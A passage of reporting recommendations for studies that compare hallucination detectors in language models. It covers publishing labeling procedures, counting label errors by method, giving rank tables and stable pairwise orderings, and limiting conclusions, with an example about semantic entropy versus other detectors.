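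- **Publish the full labeling procedure.** Include prompts, model versions, sampling settings, thresholds, rubrics and voting rules.
- **Report label errors by method.** Use a trusted sample to count false positives and missed cases in each condition. If all detectors score the same responses, show how each one scores the mislabeled responses.
- **Print the rank table.** Give the scores under every label source and mark near-ties.
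- **List the stable pairs.** Give the smallest lead for each pair and how often its order changes when the questions are resampled. Report separately how often each method comes first.
- **Limit the conclusion to those pairs.** For the six detectors, a suitable conclusion would be: "With no example questions in the prompt, semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC than perplexity and length-normalized entropy for both models and under both label sources. Whether it beat EigenScore depended on the labels."
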